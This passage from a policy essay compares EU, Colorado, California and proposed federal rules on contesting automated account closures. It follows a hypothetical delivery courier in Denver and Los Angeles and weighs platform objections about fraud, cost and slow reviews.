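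A delivery platform would almost certainly choose the appeal exception, because fraudsters would otherwise opt out of fraud detection. The rule would therefore operate mainly through that exception, which requires platforms that decide by software to offer human review. The requirement does not apply if a qualified person makes the original decision, a gap that Article 22 of the GDPR also leaves.

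California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules. Californians can sue under the state's privacy law only over certain data breaches, so a courier can't use it to sue over a sham appeal.

### Two federal bills

The Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal (FAIR) Act would make arbitration clauses and class-action waivers unenforceable in consumer, employment, antitrust and civil-rights disputes if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. Its employment provisions would cover independent contractors. A judge would decide whether the Act applied, even if the contract had a delegation clause assigning that question to an arbitrator. The House passed versions in 2019 and 2022, but the Senate has never passed one.

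Senator Ed Markey's Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, would prohibit discriminatory algorithms in decisions about work, housing, credit and other essentials. It would let people sue and would void advance arbitration agreements and group-action waivers for claims under it. The FTC would write rules on when people could appeal to a human. The 2024 bill called only for a study on individual explanations.

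| | Article 86, EU | Colorado act | California rules | FAIR Act (bill) | AI Civil Rights Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026 on its text, perhaps December 2027 in effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not law | Not law |
| Notice | Other articles, from December 2027 | Yes, by public posting | Yes, before use | No | Yes |
| Reasons | Yes | Within 30 days, in general terms | On request, with limits for trade secrets and fraud | No | Study only |
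| Chance to answer | No | Correction of data | Yes, in an appeal | In court | Left to FTC rules |
| Review | No | By a human, if commercially reasonable | Human appeal or an opt-out | By a court | Human appeal, left to FTC rules |
| Remedy | None of its own | No compensation under the act | Possible reversal, no compensation | Whatever other law provides | Damages |
| Can a contract block enforcement? | Not by an authority | No, but only the attorney general enforces | No, but only the state enforces | No | No |

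The last row makes the protection for individuals look stronger than it is. A contract can't block enforcement in Colorado or California because the rules there give individuals nothing to enforce. The two bills would let individuals sue, but only Congress can protect that right from the FAA. Of the five texts, only the AI Civil Rights Act, which isn't law, combines new duties with a right to sue that survives an arbitration clause.

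### Federal threats to state AI rules

Congress could also override the state duties themselves. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and on 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on 1 January.

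A drafter can reduce this risk by regulating the decision instead of the technology. Seattle's deactivation ordinance applies whether software or a manager closes the account, so a federal law aimed at state AI rules might not reach it. This wording also prevents a platform from escaping its duties by having a person sign off on the software's decision.

### The courier in Denver and Los Angeles

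Suppose the platform closes the courier's account in Denver in January 2027. Colorado's act covers the closure only if the work creates an employment relationship, which the platform will deny, and only if the fraud exemption doesn't apply, so the courier could easily get nothing from the act.

Suppose the courier gets past both obstacles. The platform has 30 days to describe the decision, and the courier loses $3,000 in income during that time. The courier then asks for human review and hears nothing. If the attorney general takes up the complaint at once and offers the 60-day cure period, the courier loses another $6,000 before the state can sue, and the act itself doesn't make the platform repay any of the lost income.

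In Los Angeles the courier's status as a contractor doesn't matter. If software made the decision and the platform relies on the appeal exception, the courier can send the photograph of the handover to a reviewer who must consider it. The courier can also ask how the system reached its result, although the company can withhold details that would help people defeat its fraud checks. The answer could take 45 days, and the courier could lose $4,500 in income during that time.

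If the reviewer considers everything and still gets it wrong, the Californian courier must go back to arbitration. The explanation would help there because it could show the arbitrator which records to ask for. If the platform offers no real appeal, the courier can only complain to the state.

Colorado could change the result in Denver with a few amendments. It could cover independent contractors, as California does, and set a 14-day deadline for the reviewer. It could let platforms withhold sensitive fraud signals but still require review. It could also let the attorney general order platforms to make up lost pay, which would give the courier a remedy. None of these changes mentions arbitration, so none should conflict with the FAA.

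### Objections from platforms

Companies worry that explaining account closures will teach fraudsters the rules. As in arbitration, that can justify withholding thresholds and lists of signals, but not the accusation itself. A courier needs to know that the platform believes a particular order never arrived, and a courier who faked the delivery already knows that it didn't. Grubhub is now under a legal order to tell customers why it has blocked their gift-card balances, so its fraud losses since then would be better evidence of whether explanations help fraudsters than either side's predictions.

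Whether the cost objection holds depends on the decision. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that Colorado hasn't estimated what its rules would cost businesses. It wants the rules to start at least 12 months after the final version appears. It also points out that state officials' promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. EPIC and two other advocacy groups have asked for stronger rules.

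The Chamber is right that the state should publish an estimate. On the earlier figures, a large platform could afford an hour's review of each closed work account. But spending ten minutes on each of TikTok's 15.4 million EU complaints in half a year would cost about $77 million at the same $30 an hour. A rule can reasonably require a full review for a closed work account and a lighter one for a deleted comment.

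Token review is harder to prevent, because a low reversal rate could mean either an accurate system or an idle reviewer. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, asks for reasons specific to the decision and a record of what the reviewer considered. Such records would let an agency check whether the reviewer opened the photograph. An agency could also have platforms mix in test files whose correct answers it already knows. If reviewers uphold most of the wrong decisions in those files, their approval of real cases is weak evidence that those decisions were correct.

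Platforms also argue that formal rules slow everything down, including the reinstatement of honest people. Agencies can be slow, so the concern is fair, but a statute can set a deadline for the platform. A platform that misses a 14-day limit could have to release the held money, much as Grubhub must refund a balance when it misses a step. Fraudsters might file floods of appeals to make the platform miss its deadline. Allowing one appeal per closure and a short extension for documented complications would limit that, though some honest couriers would wait longer.
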